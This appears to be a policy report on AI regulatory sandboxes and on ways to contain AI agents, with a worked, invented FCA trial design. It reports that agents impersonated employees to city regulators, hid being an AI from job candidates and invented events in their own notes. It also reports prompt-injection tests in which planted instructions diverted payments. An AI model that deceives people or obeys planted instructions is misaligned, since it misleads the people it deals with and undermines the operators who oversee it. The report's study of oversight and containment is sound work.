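In 2024 Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, launched the AI Airlock, a sandbox for medical devices. The regulator, the health service and the developers choose a regulatory problem that a product raises and work on it together, partly in simulation. The sandbox does not relax any rules, and taking part does not amount to approval.

The MHRA chose five technologies for the pilot, which ended in April 2025. One was a Philips system that uses a language model to draft the summary of a radiology report. Another, from AutoMedica, uses medical guidelines to answer clinicians' questions. A second round of seven technologies included software that takes notes during consultations.

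The MHRA's reports on the pilot deal with safety questions such as how to detect invented statements in a model's output, how to explain a result to a clinician and how to monitor a device after its sale. The Airlock resembles NEDO's laboratory project on robots more than it resembles a street trial. Its small number of products is less of a drawback for this purpose, because one good example can show that a test method misses a certain kind of error, though not how common the error is.

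The MHRA planned to use the findings to advise a national commission on regulating AI in health care, which the government set up in September 2025. That gives the Airlock a clear route to legal change, but crediting it with a new rule would still require evidence that the commission relied on a particular finding.

The AI Growth Lab, which the British government proposed in October 2025, would go further by temporarily suspending or changing specific rules for supervised trials. The government suggested trials in fields such as health care, transport and professional services. It also proposed limits to stop companies from using the scheme to escape rules on safety, consumer protection, workers' rights or intellectual property.

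This proposal is closer to a Japanese special zone than the Airlock is, because the law itself would change for the trial. The limits are sensible but may be hard to apply, because a rule that only a qualified person may sign a document can both hinder automation and protect consumers.

### Utah's agreements

Utah created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and allowed it to sign "regulatory mitigation" agreements with companies. An agreement can reduce fines, give a company time to correct a violation before the state punishes it, or set other terms for a particular product. It lasts up to 12 months and can be extended once. The state publishes the agreements, so outsiders can see what it has relaxed. Italy did not let outsiders see this for its delivery robots.

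The first company was ElizaChat, which was developing a mental health chatbot for teenagers in schools. The state wanted to know when such a product counts as unlicensed therapy. In 2025 Utah passed a law that requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and restricts advertising and the sale of users' data.

The office had studied these chatbots before the law passed, so this is one of the clearer links between an AI sandbox and a statute. It is less clear whether the trial itself influenced the law, because the legislature acted only a few months after the ElizaChat agreement. The office had also consulted clinicians and other experts, who probably contributed more than any test data.

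An agreement with the company Doctronic, announced in January 2026, went further by letting an AI system renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs without a doctor approving each one. Patients answer questions about their health, and the system decides whether to send the renewal to a pharmacy or refer the case to a doctor. The agreement excludes controlled drugs such as strong painkillers.

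Doctors review the system's first 250 prescription renewals in each drug class, after which it can renew prescriptions without this review. Tsukuba's officials never had such a target for removing the safety attendant.

By the rule of three, 250 renewals without an error would still be consistent with an error rate of 1.2%. If the system then renewed 10,000 prescriptions in that class, it could make 120 mistakes. Many would be harmless, such as an extra month of a drug that a doctor would have stopped at the next visit. But the same threshold applies to every class, and a mistake with a blood thinner is usually more serious than one with an allergy tablet. It would be better to use a larger sample for the riskier drugs and to keep checking a random selection of renewals.

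Doctronic had also reported that its system chose the same treatment plan as doctors in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. That result does not transfer easily to renewals, which depend on a patient's existing drugs and on noticing that something has changed. The Utah trial could provide evidence about renewals if the state publishes the number of renewals, the errors that doctors found and any harm to patients.

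### Texas and the SANDBOX Act

Texas has a similar scheme under a law that took effect on 1 January 2026. A company can test an AI system for up to 36 months without a licence or other authorisation that state law would normally require. The state cannot punish the company for breaking a rule the state has waived. The law's own bans still apply, including those on systems designed to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully.

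Participants must report every quarter on performance, on how they reduce risks and on feedback from users. The agency in charge reports to the legislature each year and can recommend changes to the law. As designed, this is better than Arizona's approach to self-driving cars, where companies filed no regular performance reports. The scheme is too new for a full 36-month trial to have finished, and its value will depend on how much of the quarterly data the state releases.

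Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act would create a federal scheme in which companies apply to the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy for exemptions from federal rules, with decision deadlines as short as 90 days. Exemptions would come in two-year periods and could last ten years in total. LegisLetter's *S. 2750* lists the bill's latest action as its referral to a Senate committee on 10 September 2025.

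A company would have to report any incident involving harm, economic damage or deception within 72 hours or lose its exemption, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank that supports the bill. That is stricter than California's rule for self-driving cars, which gave companies ten days to report a collision, but the company would still be reporting on itself, as Cruise did.

### Singapore's assurance sandbox

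Singapore's scheme focuses on test methods. In early 2025, the country's media and technology regulator, IMDA, and the AI Verify Foundation, which develops testing tools, ran a pilot that paired 17 organisations using AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The systems tested included chatbots and tools for hospitals and banks. The organisers turned the pilot into a permanent Global AI Assurance Sandbox in July 2025. The sandbox does not relax any laws for participants or grant approval at the end.

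The published case studies describe how each pair decided what to test and how. The pairs learned that testers should focus on the risks that matter for the particular use instead of running a general benchmark, and that they often have to create their own test data. They also found it useful to test the steps inside an application, because a correct final answer can hide a faulty step. IMDA has since drawn on this work for a "starter kit" of recommended tests for applications built on language models.

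Of the schemes that have admitted companies, Singapore's is the closest to producing a technical standard. Like NEDO's robot project, it draws on products from several companies. But its starter kit is voluntary, and another laboratory would get the same result only with the same data and scoring. Testers often use one language model to grade another, and a different grader may give different scores.

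| Scheme | Safety knowledge | Technical standards | Legal change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain's pilot | Little published on failures | Compliance guidelines, no formal standard | None clearly due to the pilot |
| UK AI Airlock | Case studies of particular risks | Possible basis for guidance | Findings intended for a national commission |
| Utah's agreements | Potentially useful data on prescriptions | None | 2025 chatbot law, partly from the office's wider study |
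| Singapore's sandbox | Case studies of testing in 17 organisations | Voluntary starter kit | None needed or sought |

### Which sandboxes have admitted AI agents?

Singapore has invited developers of AI agents to its sandbox, where they can test for risks such as data leaks and hidden instructions that hijack an agent. Utah's Doctronic trial is the most important example in real use. Doctronic's system has a much narrower task than a general-purpose agent, but it carries out several steps and can send a prescription to a pharmacy without a person's approval.

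The systems in the Airlock pilot mostly gave information to clinicians, who decided what to do. Spain chose its participants because their uses were high-risk under the AI Act, but a high-risk system may not be able to act alone. For example, a program that ranks job applicants is high-risk even if it only produces a list, while an agent that books holidays may not be. Neither scheme therefore offers much evidence about what happens when a system makes purchases or sends messages by itself.

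In the EU, the developer's choice of model may decide which authority's sandbox an agent enters. The July 2026 regulation allows the AI Office to open its own sandbox for systems it supervises directly. With some exceptions, these are systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. An agent that OpenAI builds on its own model would usually belong there, whereas a start-up's similar agent built on OpenAI's model would go to a national sandbox. The AI Office's sandbox is optional, and small and medium-sized companies would get priority.

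### What the financial sandboxes showed

Regulatory sandboxes began in finance. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first in 2016, so supporters of AI sandboxes often point to its results. The best study of those results is *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* by Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024). Because firms entered the sandbox in successive groups, the researchers could compare those that had entered with similar firms that had not.

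After entering the sandbox, firms raised about 15% more capital, and their chance of raising any capital increased by about half. They were also more likely to survive and to obtain patents. The researchers suggest this is because admission reduced uncertainty about regulation and gave investors information about the firm's quality.

The comparison matters because the regulator chose promising firms. The Future of Life Institute quotes a much larger figure: firms that completed testing received 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. Much of that difference may have existed before the firms entered the sandbox. Even the 15% could partly reflect selection, if the regulator noticed strengths that did not appear in the researchers' data.

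None of these outcomes measures harm. A firm that raised more money would count as a success in the study even if its customers had lost money. To judge safety, a researcher would need to compare something like complaints or compensation per customer between firms that had been through the sandbox and similar firms that had not. Ahern notes that there is little research on whether sandboxes work, and that policymakers disagree about whether sandboxes have increased competition.

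If investors treat admission to a sandbox as a sign of quality, customers may too, and they may be misled, because the regulator has only agreed to supervise a trial. Critics cited by The Regulatory Review similarly think the British scheme made firms look legitimate without addressing risks to the financial system as a whole.

### Deregulation under another name?

Hilary Allen, a law professor at American University and one of the main academic critics, warns against rushing into sandboxes that "roll back legal protections" to help AI thrive (Allen, 2025). The Writers Guild of America (2025) called the SANDBOX Act "sweeping deregulation" and objected that ten years is far longer than a pilot needs. According to Americans for Financial Reform, Representative Maxine Waters said a separate House proposal for AI in finance appeared to be "just more deregulation framed as innovation".

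Cruz replies that a sandbox is "not a free pass", and the James Madison Institute adds that companies would still be subject to consumer liability law. The Cato Institute, which generally favours less regulation, calls the bill promising but imperfect. Cato sees speed as the main benefit, since rules usually lag behind technology.

The charge does not apply to every scheme. The Airlock and Singapore's sandbox relax no rules, and companies that join Spain's sandbox accept extra supervision. Part of the confusion is over the word "sandbox". The OECD's *Regulatory sandboxes in artificial intelligence* describes participants as firms that get a waiver from specific rules. IAPP's *Global AI Sandboxes* (2025) separates "regulatory" sandboxes, where companies can apply for relief from rules, from "innovation" sandboxes, which give them money or practical support. The Airlock is not a regulatory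 sandbox under either definition.

Where a scheme does relax rules, their purpose matters. Lawfare gives examples of rules that American industry groups want changed. Some transport rules assume a human driver, much as Japan's lists of road uses once left out robots. A supervised exemption from such a rule may remove little protection. Another request was to relax lenders' duty to tell people why they were refused credit. That rule exists to benefit applicants, and the difficulty of explaining an AI model's decision is a reason to be careful about relaxing it.

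The SANDBOX Act is more open to the criticism than Utah's scheme. Utah's agreements last two years at most, and each concerns a particular product. Exemptions under the Act could last ten years, which is long enough for them to become the normal way of doing business. By then, a company will probably be several AI models past the one it first tested. Lawfare also points out that many of Cruz's arguments for the Act, such as competition with China, would justify deregulating AI in general.

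Sandboxes should also be judged on whether the regulator uses what it learns. The National Taxpayers Union's *Rethinking the SANDBOX Act* (2025), which supports sandboxes in principle, criticises earlier schemes at the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau for giving companies case-by-case approvals while contributing little to new rules. Tsukuba's officials had a similar problem with road-use permits. The SANDBOX Act would require annual reports to Congress on rules that Congress could safely modify. Those reports should also identify rules that are too weak. Utah's work on chatbots, for example, led the state to add duties for their developers.

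## What can replace a geographic boundary when the system is a software agent?

The closest substitute for a zone's boundary is a technical limit on whom an agent can contact and what it can do with its accounts. Limiting the number of enrolled users is simpler but protects fewer people, because an agent's mistakes often affect suppliers, officials and strangers who never enrolled.

### Five jobs and their substitutes

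| What the boundary did | Counterpart for an agent | Where the counterpart is weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Limited how many people were exposed | A fixed number of enrolled users | The agent can reach people who did not enrol |
| Capped the force of a collision, together with a speed limit | Limits on spending and permissions | Money measures only part of the harm |
| Told bystanders that a trial was on | A notice to the other party | It arrives with the contact, too late to avoid it |
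| Named the responsible authority | A lead regulator | Its powers may not cover the subject or the country |
| Made events observable | Activity logs | The effects on other people happen elsewhere |

Spending limits work best when the possible harm is a loss of money. If 1,000 agents can each spend $50 a day, their direct payments can't exceed $50,000 a day. But an agent can also do harm without spending anything. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* describes a simulated vending business in which an agent promised customers refunds it never paid and lied to suppliers about competitors' prices. Organisers therefore also need to limit what an agent may sign, send or disclose, and those limits can't all be expressed as a single number, as a speed limit can.

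Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents by having them run real businesses, combined a budget with human approval at a shop it opened in San Francisco in spring 2026. An agent called Luna handles the shop's hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000 and a credit card, but the company's staff approve significant purchases, Moneywise reports. Luna placed large unnecessary orders in the first two weeks, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Either Andon Labs' staff approved these orders or each one was too small to need approval.

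Organisers shouldn't leave disclosure to the agent. According to daily.dev's summary, *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, Luna, the agent at the same shop, did not tell job candidates that it was an AI when it judged that this would hurt its chances of hiring them. A mail or telephone system could add the notice automatically. Even then, people would see the notice only once the message had reached them, too late to avoid it as a pedestrian can avoid an approaching robot by crossing the road.

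A police station could handle most problems a robot might cause on its streets. An agent that runs a shop also hires people and signs contracts, so a lead regulator would have to refer many problems to other authorities. A clearly responsible company can handle some of them. Andon Labs formally employs the two shop workers and guarantees their pay, according to Fortune (2026), so they can complain to an ordinary employer if the agent treats them badly.

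Software has an advantage only in logging, because a computer can easily record every message and payment. It is harder to get those records to someone independent. A member of the public asked for logs separating human from AI decisions at the shop. The reply, in Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, described dozens of decisions a day, most of them made without human input, and gave examples from that week. An investigator would need the records themselves rather than a description with examples.

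### An email to someone outside the trial

Andon Labs also put an agent, Mona, in charge of a café in Stockholm. Some of its mistakes harmed only Andon Labs, which paid for the 120 eggs Mona ordered for a kitchen without a stove, for example. Other mistakes affected people who had nothing to do with the trial.

Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes Andon Labs' own account of two such cases. Mona applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit with a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police sent the application back. When Mona made ordering mistakes, it often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to correct them. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* adds that the agent impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators.

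Most of the substitutes in the table would have done little about these emails:

- **Enrolment** would not have protected the officials or suppliers, because none of them had enrolled.
- **A spending limit** would not have stopped an email, which costs almost nothing to send.
- **Disclosure** would have helped only if it reached the recipient. A screen in the café tells visitors about the experiment, according to The Express Tribune (2026), but an official reading an application elsewhere can't see it.
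- **A lead regulator** could have ordered Andon Labs to stop. If the supplier had been abroad, that regulator might have had no power to help the supplier recover a loss.
- **Logs** would have revealed the impersonation to anyone who checked them. They would not have recorded how much of the officials' time Mona wasted.

Wasting a quarter of an hour of someone's time is a minor harm, but agents can easily repeat it. If 1,000 agents each sent 20 messages a day to strangers, and each message took five minutes to deal with, the strangers would lose almost 1,700 hours a day.

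Willison thinks it is unethical to take people's time in this way, and argues that operators should approve any outgoing action that affects others. Approval would probably have worked for Mona's application, because a person who knew the street would have noticed that the sketch was wrong. It would work less well for an agent that sends hundreds of messages a day, since people who approve nearly everything tend to stop reading, as Uber's operator in Tempe stopped watching the road. Tests with approval also provide little evidence of how the agent would behave without it, a problem Tsukuba also had with attendants.

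A list of permitted recipients avoids some of this. The agent can write freely to people who have agreed to take part, and the mail system holds all other messages until a person approves them. The boundary then covers recipients as well as users, which is about as close to a geographic boundary as an email agent can get. But such a trial is less realistic because, like the mock town in Michigan, it leaves out unprepared strangers, whose reactions may be what the organisers most need to learn about.

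### Anthropic's office shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a 2025 trial in which Anthropic and Andon Labs used a boundary of this kind. The model Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set prices and answered customers, who were Anthropic employees. Andon Labs restocked the fridge and secretly played the wholesaler. Claudius could search the real web, but its email tool could not send real emails, so its messages to suppliers never reached outsiders.

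Claudius lost money. It turned down an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, sold metal cubes below cost, and let customers talk it into discounts. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. But it refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances.

On 31 March 2025, Claudius reported a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next day it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer. It then tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff, and its notes recorded a meeting with them that never took place. A regulator should therefore take activity logs from the mail and payment systems, and use an agent's own notes only as evidence of how it was handling the information it had.

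Anthropic could not explain what caused the episode. Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, and Claudius had discovered that it was using the office chat system, not email as its instructions had said.

The shop continued with newer models and better tools, and expanded to New York and London. Anthropic's follow-up, *Project Vend* (2025), reports that weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Claudius still could not make payments itself, so a person checked each purchase. One of the most useful changes was a simple procedure that required Claudius to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

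Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, partly to stop the giveaways. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But the new agent tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which lost the shop all the revenue from those sales. It approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic thinks they shared its blind spots. This small example of correlated failure is a reason not to count a second copy of a model as a safety attendant.

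A spending limit can miss a small but illegal deal. An employee asked the shop to fix a price for January onions, and the two agents drafted a contract for 400 pounds at 65 cents each, or $260. Neither noticed that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Another employee did, and the agents cancelled the plan. Few spending limits would have stopped a $260 deal, but a rule requiring approval before the agent signs a contract would have caught it.

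After several months, Anthropic's employees had grown used to the shop and mostly stopped trying to trick it. Fewer incidents at that stage could have meant the agent was improving or the testers were bored. Anthropic therefore handed the agent to reporters at *The Wall Street Journal*, who tried the setups from both phases. The agent gave away nearly all its stock within a few days and ordered a live fish, according to Fresh Cup's *A Company Gave an AI Agent Free Rein to Run a Cafe*. The older setup may partly explain this result, but it is still a reason to doubt that evidence from one group of users will hold for another, because a change of customers was enough to bring back failures that had become rarer in the office.

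Project Vend was good at finding different kinds of failure, but it did not measure how often they occur. Anthropic reports no count of errors per decision, and employees who enjoy teasing an agent are unlike ordinary shoppers.

### Markets with an agent on each side

A simulation can cut agents off from the outside world completely. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft and Arizona State University, describes a simulated market where all the customers and businesses are invented. The customers' agents look for a restaurant or a building contractor, message the businesses' agents, and pay. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, and the researchers ran each experiment five times.

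They scored each purchase with a simple formula:

utility = value × fit − price

The value is twice the average price of what the customer asked for. Fit is 1 if the order includes every item and the business has every feature the customer wanted, such as outdoor seating, and 0 otherwise. If the average price is $10, a suitable $9 meal scores 20 − 9 = 11, while a $9 meal without the outdoor seating scores 0 − 9 = −9. The researchers could add up the scores to get the total benefit to customers and compare it with the best possible result.

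When the search tool returned the three best matches, some models came close to the best result. When it returned more options, they did worse. Going from three results to 100 reduced the benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however long the list was.

The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, choosing it in 60% to 100% of cases and hardly ever choosing the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for a fast reply, though the advantage was about 4.5-fold in the mildest case they report (60% against 13.3%). In a real market, businesses would soon learn to invest in speed instead of better food.

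The researchers then planted fake awards or reviews in some business descriptions and instructions aimed at the customer's agent in others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of this planted text. With GPT-4o and two smaller models, the instructions often diverted every payment to the dishonest business. An official could not approve a test like this on the public, because real customers would lose money.

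The simulation's weakness is that its participants are simple. The customers want a fixed list of things, and neither the agents nor the businesses learn from earlier rounds. The models are also from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The results are most useful as a list of problems to look for in a trial with real people. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) proposes extending the approach to whole simulated economies, where officials could test a tax or market rule before adopting it.

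Anthropic's next experiment, *Project Deal* (2026), used real people and goods. For one week in December 2025, agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees, each with a $100 budget. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without asking the employees first, and the employees then exchanged the goods. Both parties to every deal had enrolled, so the trial avoided the problem of outsiders.

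The organisers ran four versions of the market at the same time, and only one counted. In two versions everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the weaker Haiku 4.5. This is an advantage of testing software, because no street trial can repeat the same week with the same people and a different machine.

People represented by the better model got better prices. For the same item, an Opus agent earned $2.68 more than a Haiku agent as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. The same broken bicycle sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. Yet people rated the deals as about equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 is balanced. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their Haiku results.

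Unlike a pedestrian hit by a robot, these employees did not notice the harm, which was a worse price. A regulator relying on complaints or satisfaction surveys would therefore have missed it. Anthropic found it only by comparing markets, so a log of a single market would have missed it too. The participants were volunteers from one company in a friendly setting, and the gap may be larger or smaller among strangers trying to profit from each other.

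### Controlling the links to the human economy

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a boundary for whole markets of agents. Most of the team works at Google DeepMind, which develops such agents. The paper describes a "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets in which agents trade with each other. Despite the name, a sandbox economy need not involve a regulator or be cut off from the outside.

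The main variable for Tomašev and colleagues is permeability, meaning how much the agent markets and the human economy can affect each other. With no barriers, agents take part in the existing economy, which the researchers expect to happen by default. At the other extreme, "a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless", because agents have to book real hotels and pay real businesses. The researchers want designers to choose a point in between deliberately, with more isolation for riskier sectors.

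One of the tools Tomašev and colleagues describe is a separate currency for agents, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money. Suppose each user can buy at most $50 of agent credits and agents can't borrow. If a fault makes the credits worthless, a user loses no more than $50 directly, however many trades the agents made. Tomašev and colleagues have in mind events like the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading is thought to have caused a sudden collapse in share prices.

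They also propose three layers of supervision. Automated overseers watch the market and flag suspicious activity, a second automated system can freeze an account or a payment while it gathers evidence, and people decide the hardest cases. Tamper-proof records would let investigators trace what happened. Freezing a payment is a good substitute for an attendant's shout because it can be done as fast as the agents act, and a person can undo it later. But the overseers need to differ from the agents they watch, or they may repeat the failure of Anthropic's artificial chief executive.

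A separate currency controls money far better than it controls information. An agent that can spend only credits can still email a stranger, reveal its owner's address or make a promise, so the plan needs limits on messages as well as on exchange. The plan is still a proposal, without results from a working market.

Tomašev and colleagues recommend pilots in regulatory sandboxes, and suggest testing agents that manage a university's energy grid, a city's delivery vehicles or the water supply of a farming district. All three examples are tied to a place, so a geographic boundary would still contain much of the harm from a mistake. An error in managing irrigation water, for instance, mostly affects the farms that share it.

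No single company can set the permeability of the whole economy. If one developer confines its agents to a closed market while competitors connect theirs to customers' bank accounts and inboxes, many customers will choose the more useful product.

### Why would a company enter?

That competition has already started. Consumer agents that can send email and buy things are already on sale, which is the main difference between agents and the first street robots. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Fortune, December 2026) reports that OpenAI opened its Dots agents to anyone paying $20 a month. *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (CNA, October 2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Meta's agent, Muse, by 21 October.

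A company with millions of customers can learn more from them than from a sandbox with a thousand users, but the regulator lacks that information.

Permission is still a strong reason to join a sandbox when the law reserves a task for a qualified person, as with prescription renewals in Utah, but an agent that books restaurants doesn't need that permission.

Legal certainty could appeal to more companies. Anthropic wrote in its report on Project Deal that policy and legal frameworks for models that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet". A developer might accept supervision in return for an early answer to a question such as when a customer is bound by an agent's mistaken purchase. But if the regulator publishes the answer, as it should, competitors outside the sandbox can use it without accepting supervision.

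Access may be a better incentive, because the regulator can reserve it for participants. Mona was able to apply for outdoor seating only because that police service did not require BankID, Sweden's electronic identification. Many banks and public offices do require proof of identity, which keeps agents out or may lead them to pose as their owners. Tomašev and colleagues describe digital credentials that an issuer signs and that anyone dealing with the agent can check. A sandbox could issue these to enrolled agents and revoke them if a company withheld an incident report. The banks and offices would first have to agree to accept the credentials, and they might mistake them for proof that an agent is safe.

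A government could also put agents in the position robots were in, by setting a general limit on them and lifting it only for supervised trials. If every agent needed a person's approval before emailing a stranger, a company that wanted to skip this step would have a reason to enter a sandbox. But the rule would also take a working feature away from millions of people, most of whose messages are probably harmless. A limit on contracts and payments that nobody can reverse would affect far fewer people, and a sandbox could still relax it.

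## How should a sandbox for AI agents be run?

Before an agent deals with customers, a regulator should name the legal rule that the trial might change, then agree with the company on what evidence would justify changing it. In Tsukuba, test rides began before the city and the police had agreed on this, and fourteen years later they were still arguing about what the rides had to show. Trials of robots and agents suggest eight rules for running a sandbox, some much better supported than others.

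| Rule | Episode behind it | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Name the legal rule at entry | Officials could not work out how to classify Odaiba's four-legged robots | Moderate |
| Agree in advance what evidence would change it | Tsukuba complained that the police kept adding conditions | Strong on the harm, weak on the cure |
| Vary the conditions, and remove human attendants in stages | Eiheiji's developers did this and got approval; Tsukuba kept its attendants | Strong |
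| Report near misses and exposure | Japan's police counted scooter accidents without full figures for distance | Strong |
| Publish failures | Cruise's staff did not mention to officials that the car had dragged a pedestrian | Moderate |
| Fix a decision date and name who decides | The final report on American drone sites slipped as Congress extended the programme | Moderate |
| Arrange compensation for outsiders | Peccioli's insurer set a premium without precise data on the robots' risks | Weak |
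| Re-test after model updates | Anthropic's office shop added a second agent, which tripled refunds | Moderate |

Tsukuba shows the harm of not agreeing in advance on what evidence will count, but none of the street trials had a pass mark that both sides accepted from the start. Utah's threshold for prescription renewals is the closest example.

The case for removing attendants is mainly statistical. But the Tempe crash, which happened after Uber had cut its crews from two people to one, is a warning that a developer needs something else to do an attendant's job before removing the attendant.

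The Cruise case supports automatic reports to the regulator more than it supports publication. A regulator should publish what went wrong and how much activity took place, but not an overall score, because newspapers could turn it into a ranking, as they did with California's disengagement counts.

Decision dates can also pressure officials to approve, as the last-minute approval at Eiheiji suggests. The regulator should have to decide by the set date but remain free to refuse.

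### An invented example: the shopping agent

Suppose a British company has built an agent that buys household goods and claims refunds when orders arrive late or broken. All the users in its trial have agreed to take part. The example and its numbers are invented, but the legal problem is real. British rules usually require two separate proofs of identity for an electronic payment, such as a phone and a fingerprint. This is called strong customer authentication. If users had to do it every time the agent bought washing-up liquid, the agent would save them little effort.

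The question for the trial would therefore be whether a user may authenticate once for a weekly budget and let the agent spend it. The law firm Pinsent Masons expects new rules on consent and authorisation for agents' transactions. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) would be the natural body to decide. According to a joint response from the FCA and the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), the government is taking authentication requirements out of technical standards so that the FCA can put parts of them into its own rules. In March 2026 the FCA committed to considering whether agent payments need new regulation, according to Payment Expert (2026).

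The FCA has already formed a sandbox group to test a proposed rule. FCA's *What we're learning from firms engaging with our innovation services* (2026) describes companies that planned to issue stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold the value of a currency such as the pound. The companies tested how proposed requirements could work in practice, to give the FCA evidence for its policy. A trial of AI agents could be set up the same way.

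Before admitting the company, the FCA would agree with it on what counts as a serious error. In this example, the agent makes one if it:

- spends money against the user's instructions and the user does not get it back within a week;
- makes a false statement to obtain a refund;
- gives personal data to someone who does not need it.

A near miss is any of these that a user, a retailer or a technical limit stopped in time. To pass, an agent must have a serious error rate below 1 in 10,000 transactions, established with 95% confidence and with no user checking its actions. At a million transactions a week, that would still allow about 100 serious errors a week, so the threshold is tolerable only while purchases are small.

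The FCA should also follow a similar group of people who shop for themselves, because people also order the wrong thing and exaggerate in refund claims. Japan's scooter licence test had no such comparison group.

### Three stages with real money

The company would begin in an isolated test environment with mock shops, where testers can hide hostile instructions in product pages. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports findings from a sandbox that Google and Singapore's government ran for agents that operate a computer through its screen. An agent sometimes went to arbitrary web addresses when a malicious chatbot told it to, and it often included unnecessary personal details when applying for social assistance. The shopping agent could easily make both mistakes.

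Trading with real money would follow in three stages, with each user's agent making about one transaction a week, either a purchase or a refund claim:

| Stage | Users | Weeks | Weekly spending cap per user | Who confirms the agent's actions | Transactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4 | £25 | The user, every time | 400 |
| 2 | 500 | 8 | £50 | Half of the users, chosen at random | 4,000 |
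| 3 | 2,500 | 12 | £50 | Nobody | 30,000 |

The payment system would enforce the cap. Singapore's IMDA prefers fixed controls of this kind to written instructions, which an agent may ignore. Its framework describes a payroll agent with such a limit at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company. Before each monthly run, the director of human resources issues a digital credential that limits how much the agent may transfer and which employee records it may use.

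Stage 2 would measure the errors that user confirmation prevents, which nobody measured in Tsukuba. Suppose users review 2,000 orders and reject four that would have been serious errors. Nobody has lost any money, but without confirmation the agent would have made about 20 serious errors per 10,000 transactions. That is far above the pass mark, so the agent should not go on to stage 3.

Some users will approve orders without reading them. IMDA advises organisations to track how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond, because rare overrides and fast responses may be signs of this. But rare overrides may also mean that the agent makes few mistakes. The organisers could check which is true by planting 50 wrong orders, if users agree beforehand. If users caught only 30 of them, the four real orders they rejected would suggest about seven serious errors in all.

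Until the last month of stage 3, the agent would deal only with retailers that had agreed to take part. In that month, a tenth of its transactions, about 1,000, would be with other retailers, and each message would carry an automatic label identifying it as an agent's. Even if none of these transactions had a serious error, the upper limit on the error rate for these retailers would be 3 serious errors per 1,000. The FCA could therefore reasonably confine a new rule at first to retailers that have signed up.

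### What would 30,000 clean transactions show?

Only the transactions in stage 3 count towards the pass mark, because users confirmed many of the earlier ones. By the rule of three, 30,000 transactions without a serious error give an upper limit on the serious error rate of 3/30,000, or 1 in 10,000. The company would just reach the pass mark if errors were independent, but errors made by 2,500 copies of the same agent are unlikely to be.

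Suppose the agent used 100 retailers, with 300 transactions at each. A confusing checkout page could cause several errors at the same retailer. With a correlation of only 0.1 between transactions at one retailer, the effective number of tests falls to

30,000 / (1 + 299 × 0.1) ≈ 970

and the upper limit rises to about 1 in 320. Spreading the same transactions over 1,000 retailers would give about 7,700 effective tests and a limit of about 1 in 2,600. Adding retailers is therefore a cheap way to improve the evidence, though it does not help with a fault that affects the agent everywhere, such as misreading dates.

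Neither version of the trial would reach the pass mark once the calculation allows for correlation. The FCA could require a much larger trial, or accept a looser limit if an automatic brake stopped every copy of the agent after the first serious error. The brake seems better because it works best against clustered errors. The FCA would have to decide before stage 3, using a cautious estimate of the correlation from the earlier tests.

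### Advancing, halting and deciding

The agreement between the FCA and the company would also state what happens after good and bad results:

- **Advance:** the agent moves to the next stage if it has made no serious errors, including ones that a user prevented, and the company can explain every near miss.
- **Halt:** every copy stops after a serious error, a payment above the cap or a gap in the activity logs. The stage starts again from zero once the company has fixed the cause.
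- **End:** the trial is over if the company conceals an incident, if the agent makes a serious error in a repeat of stage 3, or if the decision date arrives.

The company should get one repeat of stage 3 because even a very good agent can fail by chance. If errors are independent and an agent's true rate of serious errors is 1 in 100,000, ten times better than the pass mark requires, it still has about a 26% chance of making at least one in 30,000 transactions. A repeat lowers its chance of failing to about 7%. But it also raises the chance that an agent with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 will pass, from 5% to almost 10%, and with unlimited repeats that agent would eventually pass.

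A named FCA committee would decide 40 weeks after the first user joined. The three stages take 24 weeks and repeating the last one takes 12, which leaves four weeks for the review. The committee could allow a single authentication for weekly budgets up to £50, for any company that met the same conditions. It could instead keep the present rule, or tighten it if the agent had lied in refund claims. If the committee did nothing, the exemption would lapse, as exemptions do in South Korea. The FCA would publish its reasons, the number of transactions, the failures and the near misses.

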